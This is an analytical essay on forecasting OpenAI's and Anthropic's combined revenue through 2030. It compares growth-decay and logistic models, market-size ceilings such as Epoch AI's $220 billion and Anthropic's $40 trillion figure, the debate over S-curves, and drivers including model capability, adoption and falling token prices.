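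| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | 13 in 2025 to 100 in 2028 | 2.3x, 2x, 1.6x | 2.4 years |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 4.7 in 2025 to 70 in 2028 | 3.2x, 2.6x, 1.8x | 2.0 years |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 36 in 2026 to 350 in 2030 | 2.1x, 1.9x, 1.6x, 1.5x | 3.3 years |
| Goldman Sachs for Anthropic, November 2026 | 52 in 2026 to 685 in 2030 | 2.6x, 1.8x, 1.8x, 1.5x | 2.6 years |

OpenAI's older plan comes from Epoch AI's 2025 comparison, and Anthropic's comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). Anthropic's plan put 2026 revenue at $15.2 billion, less than a third of what analysts now expect.

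OpenAI's newer figures come from a private July 2026 presentation related to a computing deal, reported by the Financial Times and relayed in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Sees Burning Through $278 Billion by 2030* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* adds that OpenAI expects total revenue of $840 billion over the five years. Steady growth of 1.8x a year from $36 billion to $350 billion would bring in only about $760 billion, so the plan must have growth that slows over time. The yearly multiples in the table are a reconstruction. A smooth decline that matches the $36 billion, $350 billion and $840 billion figures starts at 2.1x and ends at 1.5x.

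Goldman Sachs projects that Anthropic's revenue will reach $136 billion in 2027 and $442 billion in 2029, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs projects Anthropic revenue above $600B by 2030* (2026). Its projection for 2030 is about $685 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*. Goldman was helping to sell Anthropic's shares when it showed these numbers to a prospective investor, so they deserve some skepticism. The research firm New Street, which began covering the stock with a "buy" rating, projects $505 billion for 2030, according to CNA's *New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating*.

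Anthropic's share prospectus gives no forecast, but *Anthropic Expects Mind-Blowing $200 Billion Revenue in 2028 as IPO Looms* (Duprey, 2026) reported that in August the company was pitching investors on revenue of $200 billion in 2028. Goldman's path implies roughly $245 billion for that year.

Adding OpenAI's $350 billion to Goldman's $685 billion for Anthropic gives a little over $1 trillion of revenue during 2030. From the common starting point of $130 billion and 3x growth, that corresponds to a half-life of about a year and nine months, or about a year and a half with New Street's figure for Anthropic. Both half-lives are shorter than those in the companies' own plans because both plans start from growth slower than 3x.

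The projections for next year are less settled than those for 2030. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) reports an unverified figure for OpenAI, and nobody has published whether it means revenue over the whole of 2027 or a run rate. The analysts' consensus for Anthropic's 2027 revenue is $126.9 billion, with estimates from $105 billion to $153.9 billion. If OpenAI's $105 billion is a full year's revenue, the two companies would together take in $232 billion, almost exactly what constant tripling from $130 billion would bring. If it is a run rate at the end of the year, they would take in about $200 billion, which fits a very sharp slowdown, with a half-life of nine months.

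In October, OpenAI expected a run rate of $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026). To get there, its run rate had to grow about 40% in three months, from nearly $50 billion in September.

### Whether AI is following the pattern

A growth half-life makes sense only if the growth rate is falling, and it mostly hasn't fallen from year to year. The combined run rate grew 3.1x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and about 4.3x in 2026. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's own growth rate dropped abruptly at the end of 2023 and then held steady, which looks like a single step down rather than a gradual decline.

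You and Bye suggest that each breakthrough starts its own S-curve and that total revenue is the sum of the curves, which would reconcile these jumps with a fading growth rate. GPT-3 was a niche product that earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then took the company past $1 billion, and growth slowed to 3x in 2024. Coding agents, which write and run software largely on their own, may have repeated the pattern. You and Bye think these agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. It is hard to know how many more thresholds lie ahead, such as agents that can handle large projects or automate office work outside programming.

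One more threshold could more than double projected revenue for 2030. Suppose that growth has a one-year half-life, but a new product at the end of 2028 pushes the pace back up to 3x, after which it fades again. Revenue then reaches $1.4 trillion at the end of 2030, instead of $0.57 trillion without the new product. A two-year half-life with no new product gives the same $1.4 trillion, so a forecaster could not distinguish the two histories by the 2030 total alone.

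If capabilities stopped improving, revenue would still grow for a while as more people adopted the existing models. You and Bye argue that if the combined run rate passes $300 billion by August 2027 and progress then freezes, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. In the growth-decay model, if revenue is doubling each year at that point, the growth rate would need a half-life of about 1.2 years for revenue to reach $1 trillion. That is plausible, but much longer than the nine months suggested by the record of large companies.

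Some sources of Anthropic's recent growth look hard to repeat. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, according to Kahawatungu, a Kenyan news site that summarized the prospectus, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Another year at that rate would bring the same customers to about 81 times their 2025 spending. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, already pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), so the number of such customers in that group cannot double. Growth would have to come from smaller firms, other countries or much larger bills.

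Anthropic tells investors to expect a slowdown. It cautions in its prospectus that its growth rate "may not be sustainable" and "may decrease", Kahawatungu reports. It also warns that growth could slow "more rapidly than we anticipate" as the market matures, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). These warnings, and the firmer one that Ehsan found in the November amendment, give little information about timing, because Anthropic provides no rate or date and companies that sell shares have a strong legal reason to mention anything that could go wrong.

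After Anthropic disclosed that revenue growth had dropped by about two-thirds between the second and third quarters of 2026, some investors lowered their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Have No Idea How Close the AI Bubble Is to Popping*, a commentary from the same weeks, treats the slow quarter as the point where exponential growth turns into an S-curve and predicts that revenue will most likely "keep plateauing". Weeks later, Anthropic reported that its run rate had risen 14% in October.

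Taken literally, the two quarters imply a half-life of about two and a half months for the growth rate. Growth in the fourth quarter would then be 18%, and annualized revenue would never pass about $91 billion. Annualized revenue rose 14% in October alone, which is most of the growth projected for the quarter. The same fit to the last three quarters of 2025, when growth fell from 107% to 77% to 49%, would have given a half-life of seven months and a ceiling of about $26 billion, but annualized revenue was $46 billion two quarters later.

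Such a fit would be difficult even with clean data. Starting from growth of 3x a year, a one-year half-life and a three-year half-life produce revenues only 1.5% apart after one quarter, which is less than the effect of Anthropic's method of counting cloud sales on the combined run rate. After a year the gap is 21%, about the size of the ordinary year-to-year variation in the combined growth rate. By the end of 2028 it reaches 77%, roughly twice what two years of such variation would produce. These comparisons assume a known starting rate, but estimates of the pace in late 2026 range from 2.4x to 3x.

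## Projecting towards a ceiling

In the growth-decay model, the ceiling follows from how quickly growth fades. In a logistic projection, the forecaster first sets the ceiling, which is the most revenue the market could ever supply, and growth slows as revenue approaches it.

### The logistic curve

Let K be the ceiling, R the revenue, and r the continuous growth rate that revenue would have if the ceiling were infinitely far away. The growth rate at any moment is

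r × (1 − R/K).

The part in brackets is the unsold share of the market. With a ceiling of $10 trillion and r = 1.10 (tripling each year), revenue grows at a pace of 2.7x a year when it reaches $1 trillion, 1.7x at $5 trillion and 1.1x at $9 trillion.

Starting from current revenue R₀ and applying this rule continuously gives

R(t) = K / (1 + A × e^(−rt)), with A = (K − R₀)/R₀.

A is the unsold part of the market divided by current revenue. At t = 0 the exponential equals 1 and the formula gives R₀. As t increases, the exponential shrinks towards zero and revenue approaches K.

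Revenue rises by r × R × (1 − R/K) dollars a year. That product is small when revenue is small and small again when the market is nearly full, and it peaks when revenue is exactly half the ceiling. At that point A × e^(−rt) equals 1, so the steepest part of the curve comes at

t = ln(A)/r.

With a $10 trillion ceiling and revenue of $130 billion today, A is 9.87/0.13, or 75.9. Its natural logarithm is 4.33, and dividing that by the growth rate of 1.10 gives 3.9 years until revenue reaches half the ceiling. At the end of 2030, four years out, the exponential term is 1/3⁴, or 1/81, so revenue is 10/(1 + 75.9/81), or $5.2 trillion.

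The table gives the combined run rate at the end of each year, in trillions of dollars.

| Ceiling | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 | Steepest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.7 years (September 2028) |
| $10 trillion | 0.38 | 1.06 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 3.9 years (December 2030) |
| $40 trillion | 0.39 | 1.14 | 3.2 | 8.4 | 28 | 5.2 years (March 2032) |
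| None | 0.39 | 1.17 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 95 | |

Doubling the ceiling from $10 trillion to $20 trillion delays the steepest point by only about 0.6 years, from 3.9 years out to 4.6. The steepest point comes when revenue reaches half the ceiling, so doubling the ceiling means revenue must double once more to get there, and revenue that triples every year doubles every 7.6 months. An error of a factor of ten in the ceiling shifts the date by about two years, but it makes the final level wrong by the full factor of ten.

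The $40 trillion row is also hard to believe because, in both 2031 and 2032, the two companies' revenue would rise by more dollars than world GDP would at 5% growth. This could happen only if the economy grew much faster or a huge amount of spending shifted to the two companies from other firms and from wages.

The logistic model stays close to its initial growth rate for longer than the growth-decay model, then slows more sharply. With a two-year half-life, the growth-decay model projects revenue of $1.4 trillion at the end of 2030 and eventually levels off at $3.1 trillion. A logistic curve with the same ceiling projects $2.4 trillion at the end of 2030.

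With r fixed at 1.10, growth starts slightly below 3x because revenue already takes up part of the market. The effect is noticeable only for the $1 trillion ceiling, where growth starts at 2.6x. Keeping the ceiling fixed in dollars while the economy grows also makes little difference. If the $40 trillion ceiling rose 5% a year, revenue at the end of 2030 would be $8.6 trillion instead of $8.4 trillion.

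### Where ceilings come from

Companies that sell shares often present investors with a *total addressable market*. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (Nolan, 2026) defines this as the annual revenue a company could theoretically earn if it captured all of the relevant market. The number depends mostly on what counts as relevant. The data company Snowflake counts its potential customers and estimates what each could spend, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. Airbnb and Uber instead counted all spending on the activity they were part of. For Airbnb, this was $3.4 trillion across short stays, long stays and travel experiences.

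In 2019, Uber estimated its total market at $6 trillion, the value of all the miles people travel by private car and public transport worldwide. Analysts called the figure aggressive marketing at the time. According to Epoch AI's figures, Uber's yearly revenue was less than 1% of that six years later.

#### Epoch AI's $220 billion

In October 2025, Epoch AI examined whether OpenAI could reach $100 billion of revenue in 2028 and roughly estimated, in four steps, how much money was available.

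1. The world economy produces about $110 trillion a year.
2. Tasks that people can do remotely account for about 20% of that, or $22 trillion. Epoch AI had earlier put the share at about a third of work tasks in the United States, and assumed it was lower elsewhere.
3. Current and near-term AI products could raise productivity on those tasks by 10% on average, which is worth $2.2 trillion.
4. OpenAI could collect 10% of that gain, or $220 billion.

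Epoch AI called the last two percentages speculative and noted that some estimates of AI's effect on productivity are negative. For the share collected, it cited an estimate that consumers gain about ten times as much from AI as they pay for it.

Just over a year later, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic is 59% of $220 billion. Their total is a fairer comparison than OpenAI's run rate alone because Epoch AI expected competitors to take part of the revenue. You and Bye cite Exponential View's estimate that the whole industry had reached 80% of $220 billion by June 2026.

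If the ceiling were $220 billion, growth should already have slowed sharply. In the logistic model, revenue that is still tripling each year at 59% of its ceiling must have an r of about 2.7, so it would have grown nearly 15x a year when it was a tiny fraction of the ceiling. The combined run rate has not grown more than 4.7x in any calendar year since the start of 2024, so either the ceiling is much higher than $220 billion or growth is about to fall sharply.

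Epoch AI says in a footnote that its estimate covers what companies could capture in three years with the capabilities of the time, and that the eventual market for AI is "much larger".

#### Anthropic's $40 trillion

The largest figure of this kind is in Anthropic's prospectus, which puts the economic value of knowledge workers' work at more than $40 trillion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic does not call this a total addressable market, but it clearly implies that it is one. Nolan reports that the company was preparing a figure of $30 trillion for investors in August, so the figure grew by a third before the October filing. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* adds that it comes largely from data on wages and labour income.

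Alex Brunicki, an investor at the venture capital firm Backed VC, explained the logic to Nolan. Older software made workers more productive but rarely replaced them, so its market was the budget for software. If Claude can do a piece of work from start to finish, its market is what employers pay people to do that work.

A broader version of this ceiling would include all wages, which Patel put at "upwards of $50 trillion" worldwide in his interview with Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's narrower figure of $22 trillion for remote tasks is a little over half of Anthropic's figure for knowledge work, though the two categories sound similar. A projection that starts from these figures could be off by a factor of two because of the definition alone.

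The prospectus also cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* compares this with a single year's world GDP, although the estimate covers several years. If it runs from 2026 to 2031, it averages less than $4 trillion a year, under a tenth of the $40 trillion that appears in the same document.

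#### From the value of work to revenue

To turn the value of work into a revenue ceiling, a forecaster must assume what share of that value AI companies collect. The share depends on how much of the work AI affects, the gain on that part, and how much of the gain AI companies capture. The table shows the resulting ceilings in trillions of dollars a year.

| Work counted | 1% collected | 5% | 10% | 25% |
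|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote tasks, $22 trillion | 0.22 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Knowledge work, $40 trillion | 0.4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| All wages, $50 trillion | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 |

Epoch AI multiplies two assumptions of 10% to get 1%, so its $220 billion figure is in the top left cell of the table. The labs now collect about 0.3% of the value of knowledge work. The $1 trillion ceiling in the worked example is 2.5% of that value, and the $10 trillion ceiling is a quarter.

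AI companies could reach a ceiling of $40 trillion only by collecting the full value of the work. Employers would then pay as much for AI as they now pay people, and would have little reason to switch. The tech analyst Fred Hickey, quoted by Nolan, thought even the earlier $30 trillion figure absurd because it was close to the entire GDP of the United States. His objection is fair if investors read the number as possible revenue, but weaker if they read it as the value of the work, which fits within world GDP of $118 trillion.

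The share of the work's value that AI companies collect is much harder to estimate than the value itself, and competition could lower it. Brunicki expects pressure from companies that adopt industry-specific models built on cheaper open-source systems. A law firm that saves $1 million with AI might pay $300,000 for it if there is only one supplier, but $20,000 if there are ten.

The amount of work could also grow if cheap AI takes on jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do, which would make $40 trillion too low. Anthropic makes a similar point in the prospectus, describing its near-term opportunity as expanding the value of knowledge work.

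#### What investors need

Share prices also imply a level of revenue. In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, the newsletter writer econjared estimated that Anthropic would need about $519 billion of annual revenue to justify a $2 trillion valuation. This assumes that investors want a 10% annual return until 2031 and that the company will then trade at the same multiple of earnings as other large technology companies. With revenue of $251 billion, Anthropic would be worth about half as much. It went public at $1.5 trillion, so by the same proportion it would need roughly $390 billion.

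That is far below most of the ceilings in the table. Even with a combined ceiling of $1 trillion, the two companies would be earning about $970 billion a year at the end of 2031, and Anthropic's current 62% share of that would be $600 billion. A buyer of Anthropic's stock has to believe that revenue will keep growing quickly for several years and that Anthropic will keep its share of it, but not that the market will reach $40 trillion, or even $2 trillion.

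The Economist calculated that the AI industry as a whole must bring in around $3 trillion of revenue by 2030 to earn investors a conventional return, Truthdig reports. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to earn all of it, their logistic ceiling would have to be at least $4.1 trillion, or about a tenth of the value of knowledge work.

### A fixed list of tasks

Each of these ceilings depends on which tasks AI can do and customers will pay for. Epoch AI's ceiling covers the remote tasks that the products of late 2025 could speed up. If later products speed up the same tasks by 30% instead of 10%, the ceiling triples to $660 billion, even if the world economy and value capture stay the same. If they also begin to do physical work, the ceiling will cover more tasks.

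Some revenue falls outside the list. Advertising on ChatGPT has reached an annualized $3 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*, or about 6% of OpenAI's run rate. This money comes from marketing budgets, which a calculation based on employers' wage bills does not count.

Conversely, revenue from a fixed list can run out while models keep improving. Eric Glyman, co-chief executive of the corporate card company Ramp, which sees what tens of thousands of American businesses spend on AI, thinks this has started to happen. In Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026), he says that for about two months, cuts in the price of AI had stopped increasing use enough to offset them. He thinks this is because many tasks need only a certain level of ability. In his example, accounting might need a model with an IQ of 120, so one with an IQ of 150 would add little. He suspects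 that businesses could shift much of their spending on the most advanced models to simpler ones.

If Glyman is right, each task has its own ceiling, and the total rises only when models become able to do new tasks. But his evidence is thin. It covers only two months of spending by his customers, which are American businesses, and 1% of them account for 80% of the spending on tokens, so a few large firms trimming their budgets could produce the pattern. Anthropic's run rate also rose 14% in October, one of the two months. Glyman says that the change "may not be permanent" and that a new family of models could reverse it.

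### Why early revenue cannot reveal the ceiling

Early revenue data can't replace estimates of market size for finding the ceiling, because growth barely slows while revenue is far below it. When revenue is 1% of the ceiling, the bracket in the growth formula equals 0.99, so growth has slowed by only 1%. If the ceiling were $13 trillion, the combined run rate would be 1% of it and growing 2.97x a year instead of 3x.

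Nobody can measure growth that precisely. Estimates of the combined pace in late 2026 run from 2.4x to 3x a year. Epoch AI allowed a two-week margin of error when dating revenue figures from press reports, and an error of that size changes revenue by about 4% when it is tripling every year.

More years of revenue data would help distinguish between possible ceilings, but only slowly. Projections with ceilings of $10 trillion and $40 trillion differ by 2% after one year, 8% after two and 23% after three, and ordinary variation in yearly growth has been large enough to hide gaps of that size. The gap doesn't exceed the typical effect of four years of such variation until the end of 2030, when it reaches 62%. By then, revenue would already be at half of the lower ceiling.

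#### Solving for the ceiling

Fitting the curve to actual revenue shows how unstable the answer is. In a logistic curve, 1/R equals a constant, 1/K, plus a term that shrinks by the same proportion each year. Three evenly spaced figures are therefore enough to solve for K. Call their reciprocals y₀, y₁ and y₂. The yearly shrinkage is

b = (y₁ − y₂)/(y₀ − y₁),

and the ceiling follows from

1/K = y₀ − (y₀ − y₁)/(1 − b).

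The combined run rate was $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion a year later and $130 billion at the end of 2026. These figures give b = 0.21 and a ceiling of $1.3 trillion. The next table repeats the calculation with slightly different figures for the end of 2026.

| Combined run rate, end of 2026 | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|
| $125 billion | $0.8 trillion |
| $130 billion | $1.3 trillion |
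| $135 billion | $3.3 trillion |
| $139 billion or more | none |

The first row is roughly what the total would be if Anthropic subtracted its cloud partners' fees. This accounting change lowers the logistic ceiling by more than a third, though it barely moves the crossing date of a constant-growth projection. Increasing the total by 7% removes the ceiling, because the growth rate in 2026 would then match or exceed the rate in 2025, and a logistic curve's growth rate can only fall.

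Adding the figure for the start of 2024 does not help, because growth sped up between 2024 and 2025, and no single logistic curve can reproduce that.

#### How much of the curve a fit needs

Modis's *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* uses about 35,000 fits to simulated data to derive a rule of thumb for how accurately a fit determines the curve. The rule assumes that the data cover at least half of the S-curve and are accurate to better than 10% at each point. But revenue would not reach half of even a $1 trillion ceiling until September 2028, and Epoch AI allowed for errors of about 30% in the older revenue figures.

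The method works well when the data cover most of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits cumulative US crude oil output from traditional wells. The data cover 85% of the curve, and the fit gives the final total to within 2.8% and the midpoint, June 1976, to within three months. But a forecaster with that much of the curve is describing a slowdown that happened decades ago.

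In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) fitted only points left of the midpoint and found that the procedure may fail or give very wide margins of error. A few points spread along the whole curve are better than many at one end, so using monthly instead of yearly revenue figures would not solve the problem.

A straight line on a logarithmic chart can also fit data in which growth has begun to slow. *Distinguishing logistic curves*, a forum post, plots a logistic curve up to its midpoint beside an exponential, and the two are almost indistinguishable by eye. The logistic curve's growth rate starts near r = 1 and has halved by the midpoint, while the exponential's is 0.69 throughout. Someone who fitted the exponential would see steady growth at the lower rate and miss the slowdown.

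Logistic fits tend to put the ceiling too low. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) warns that a fitted S-curve flattens "as early and as low" as the fitting constraints allow. A pause in growth will therefore tend to produce a ceiling just above the latest figure.

Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, pointed out in October that Anthropic had added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter but only $5.2 billion in the third. He estimated that revenue had barely grown between July and September. On a logistic curve, dollar increases shrink once revenue passes half of its ceiling. Fitting the curve to the first three quarters of 2026 gives a ceiling of about $19 billion a quarter, or $77 billion a year. Anthropic's run rate was already above that by the end of October, at $81 billion.

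OpenAI's two flat months in the autumn are open to the same misreading.

### The argument about sigmoids

People who doubt projections of AI growth often say that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, or S-curve. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander accepts this but argues that it is nearly useless for forecasting, because it gives no information about when the curve will bend.

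Alexander collects cases where forecasters expected a trend to change too soon. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates in various countries would level off, but they kept falling. Successive forecasts of solar power assumed that installations would stop accelerating, but each year installations grew at the same rate as before.

His leading example is about AI capability rather than revenue. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, and had found that this length was growing exponentially. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and found that its steepest point had already passed, on June 6, 2025. The logistic curve's average squared error was about a twelfth of the exponential's. According to Alexander, the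 next model released after the analysis exceeded the curve's projection.

The close fit was misleading because Ge and colleagues minimized errors in the task length itself, so a miss on the newest models, which had by far the longest tasks, counted for much more than a miss on older ones. METR avoided this by fitting the logarithm of task length. The logistic curve also had an extra parameter to adjust. Ge and colleagues conceded that the errors of the two fits were not directly comparable, called continued exponential growth plausible, and said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are. Alexander presents their fit as a failed prediction, which is a little harsh, but it did fail as soon as new data arrived.

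He thinks the best way to predict a bend in a growth curve is to understand the process behind it. In an epidemic, a forecaster can estimate how many people are susceptible before most of them have caught the disease, and that number sets the ceiling. A logistic forecast works when the ceiling is estimated independently of the curve in this way. Market-size estimates are meant to provide such a ceiling for AI revenue, but the share of knowledge work that two companies can charge for is much less certain than the number of people in a city.

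When nobody understands the process, Alexander defaults to Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the AI Futures Project also draws on. He dates the AI trend from 2019 and gets a median of seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two (two years divided by the nine that would have passed by then since 2019).

The same formula gives bad results for long projections of revenue. After three years of tripling, it gives a 3/9.5, or 32%, chance that the tripling lasts another 6.5 years, long enough for the two companies' revenue to equal world GDP. That is far too high, because the world economy limits revenue, whereas nothing obvious limits the length of a task. Lindy's law is meant for cases of complete ignorance, but here the forecaster knows that revenue has a limit and roughly the largest that limit could be.

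Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve*, a commentary from October 2025, argues the opposite. Moore's Law, the steady improvement of computer chips, was limited by the physics of heat at the scale of atoms. The growing value of networks, which drove the spread of the internet, was limited by the size of the human population. For AI, the commentary suggests that the limit could be power and water for data centres, a financial panic, or disillusionment if the technology falls short of its promises. Airspeed records, which Alexander himself uses as an example, rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, partly because nobody wanted to pay for anything faster.

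Earlier technologies are good evidence that AI revenue will level off, and the comparison with world GDP makes it close to certain that growth of 3x a year will not last. But they are poor evidence of where revenue will level off, because chips, networks and aircraft each reached limits specific to them, which don't help to choose between a ceiling of $1 trillion and one of $10 trillion for AI.

Alexander's argument shows that "it is flattening now" does not follow from "it must flatten". His examples cannot show how often forecasts of a plateau are wrong, because he chose them for being wrong and did not count the correct ones. The argument also does not support long extrapolations of revenue, because even a generous ceiling slows growth within a few years. With all $40 trillion of knowledge work as the ceiling, the growth rate in the logistic model still falls to half its present level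 by March 2032.

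## What sets the growth rate: capability, adoption, prices and computing capacity

Revenue data cannot yet distinguish steady growth from growth that is slowing or nearing a ceiling, so the choice between projections must depend on what makes revenue grow. Customers spend more when models can do more of their work, and when existing models are used by more people and for more tasks. Meanwhile, the price per unit of use has been falling quickly. Developers also need computing capacity to serve customers, and they have to order it a year or two before they know how much customers will want.

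### Better models and wider use

You and Bye distinguish two sources of growth, progress (better models) and diffusion (wider use of existing models). Diffusion usually slows after a few years because fewer potential customers remain. Progress can add revenue as long as models improve, and You and Bye expect them to keep improving for at least a few years.

The main question for them is whether each new level of capability starts its own S-curve, as ChatGPT and coding agents seem to have done, or whether frontier AI as a whole saturates like other products.

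Successive waves of products can sustain fast growth only if the waves keep getting bigger. If each wave is k times as large as the last and a new one arrives every n years, revenue is multiplied in the long run by k^(1/n) a year. With three years between waves, roughly the gap between ChatGPT and coding agents, annual tripling requires each wave to be 27 times as large as the last. Suppose the ChatGPT wave was worth $18 billion a year, the combined run rate in August 2025. Coding agents would then have to bring in nearly $500 billion a year, and the next wave about $13 trillion. If waves arrived every year, each would need to be only three times as large as the last.

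So far, a rising number of customers explains little of the growth. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* put the share of businesses paying for AI at 45% in November 2025, unchanged over the month. Ramp thought the effect of earlier improvements had worn off and another surge would need a step change, such as better models. Coding agents improved markedly at about that time, and by August 2026 the share had reached 56.1%, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). The share therefore grew by about a quarter while the combined run rate more than tripled. In August it rose by only 0.4 percentage points.

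Anthropic's accounts also show that most of its growth came from existing customers. Customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, while total revenue has grown about twelvefold, so roughly three-quarters of revenue comes from customers who were already paying a year ago. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, and many of these must be old customers whose bills grew.

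It is harder to tell why those bills grew. A company that spends nine times as much may have found that a newer model can do work the old one couldn't. Or it may have given Claude to nine times as many employees, a kind of growth that ends when every employee has it.

Amodei described two fast exponentials in his February 2026 interview with Patel, one for what models can do and a second, following it, for their spread through the economy. He said that large companies adopt the coding tool Claude Code months later than start-ups because they have to get it past their lawyers and security teams and then set it up for everyone. Patel replied that people blame slow diffusion when the model can't do the job. He argued that an AI should be easier to bring in than a new employee, because it can read all of a company's files in minutes and its copies don't need separate vetting, yet companies still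 hire people.

If Amodei is right, revenue would keep growing for some time even if models stopped improving. If Patel is right, a stall in revenue would mean that there was no more work that models could do. A ninefold rise in spending by existing customers suggests that company procedures do little to slow adoption, at least in software development, though other kinds of work may be different. The economist Benjamin Moll, whom Fortune quotes, thinks that people in the AI industry predict explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own part of the economy.

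### Tying revenue to capability

The capability measure in the AI Futures Project's revenue method is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. The tenfold rise in revenue for every 15 points can be written as

R = R₀ × 10^(ΔE/15),

where ΔE is the rise in the index. Each point adds about 17% to revenue.

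The formula makes the revenue forecast depend on the pace of AI research. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without such reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. The formula gives revenue growth of 8.6x a year at 14 points and 2.5x at 6 points. In the AI Futures Project's full model, the index rises with better software and by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in training compute. A slowdown in data-centre construction would therefore reduce revenue growth, and AI systems that speed up AI research would raise it, but a line fitted to revenue over time can't include either effect.

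The forecasters' lower assumption of 5x to 7x a year reflects the slowdown they expect and the causes of revenue growth that their formula leaves out, such as the share of computing capacity that serves customers instead of training models, and the profit margin on that service. They also doubt that revenue must rise exponentially with the index. They adjust for all of this by judgement, without a calculation.

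As a rough check, the table compares the best published score at each of three dates with the run rate of the developer earning the most at the time.

| Date | Highest run rate | Best score | Points per tenfold rise in revenue since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $5.5 billion (OpenAI) | 142.7 | |
| Start of 2026 | $21 billion (OpenAI) | 155.1 | 21 |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion (Anthropic) | 162.5 | 15 |

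Over the whole period, revenue grew tenfold for about every 18.5 points the index rose. If the index rises 15 points a year, revenue would grow 6.5x a year, which is within the forecasters' range. The 15-point rule fits the first seven months of 2026 but overestimates growth in 2025.

The model's estimate of capability's effect probably includes growth that had other causes. Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on computing in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A rise of that size cannot recur many times. Better models surely contributed to it, but so did the shortage of capacity, which meant Anthropic sold almost everything it could serve.

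The index also misses some of what customers pay for. You and Bye date the take-off of coding agents to Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 150.0 in November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.1 six days earlier, yet it was Anthropic's run rate that more than tripled in the following quarter. The scores are also uncertain. The 90% interval for Fable 5 spans 6.4 points, which, under the formula, corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in revenue.

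The formula seems more useful for projections over several years than for the next few quarters. The index has climbed fairly steadily since late 2024, but combined revenue grew at a pace of 11x a year in early 2026 and 3x or less in the autumn. Over longer periods, the formula has the same problem as any exponential, because projected growth does not slow as revenue approaches a market's limit. If the index rose about 45 more points, which would take three years at the current pace, the companies' projected revenue would equal world GDP.

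### Falling prices

OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% that September, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The research firm Morningstar estimates that the cost of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents.

Usage has to rise to make up for such price cuts. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* finds that businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 by late summer, 41% less. A software company that processed 100 billion tokens a month would have paid $115,000 a month at the March price and $68,000 at the late-summer price. At the lower price, it would have to process 169 billion tokens a month for its supplier to earn the same amount, and 507 billion for its supplier to earn three times as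 much.

| Fall in price | Use needed to keep revenue level | Use needed to triple revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Claude Opus, September) | 1.25x | 3.75x |
| 41% (Ramp's average since March) | 1.7x | 5.1x |
| 80% (an OpenAI flagship, July) | 5x | 15x |
| 97% (same performance, since the end of 2024) | 34x | 102x |

Ramp's figure differs greatly from Morningstar's partly because they cover different dates, and partly because Morningstar holds performance constant while Ramp measures what businesses pay. Customers have tended to move to newer, more expensive models instead of getting the same quality for less. If older models became good enough that customers stopped upgrading, the average price they pay would fall much faster.

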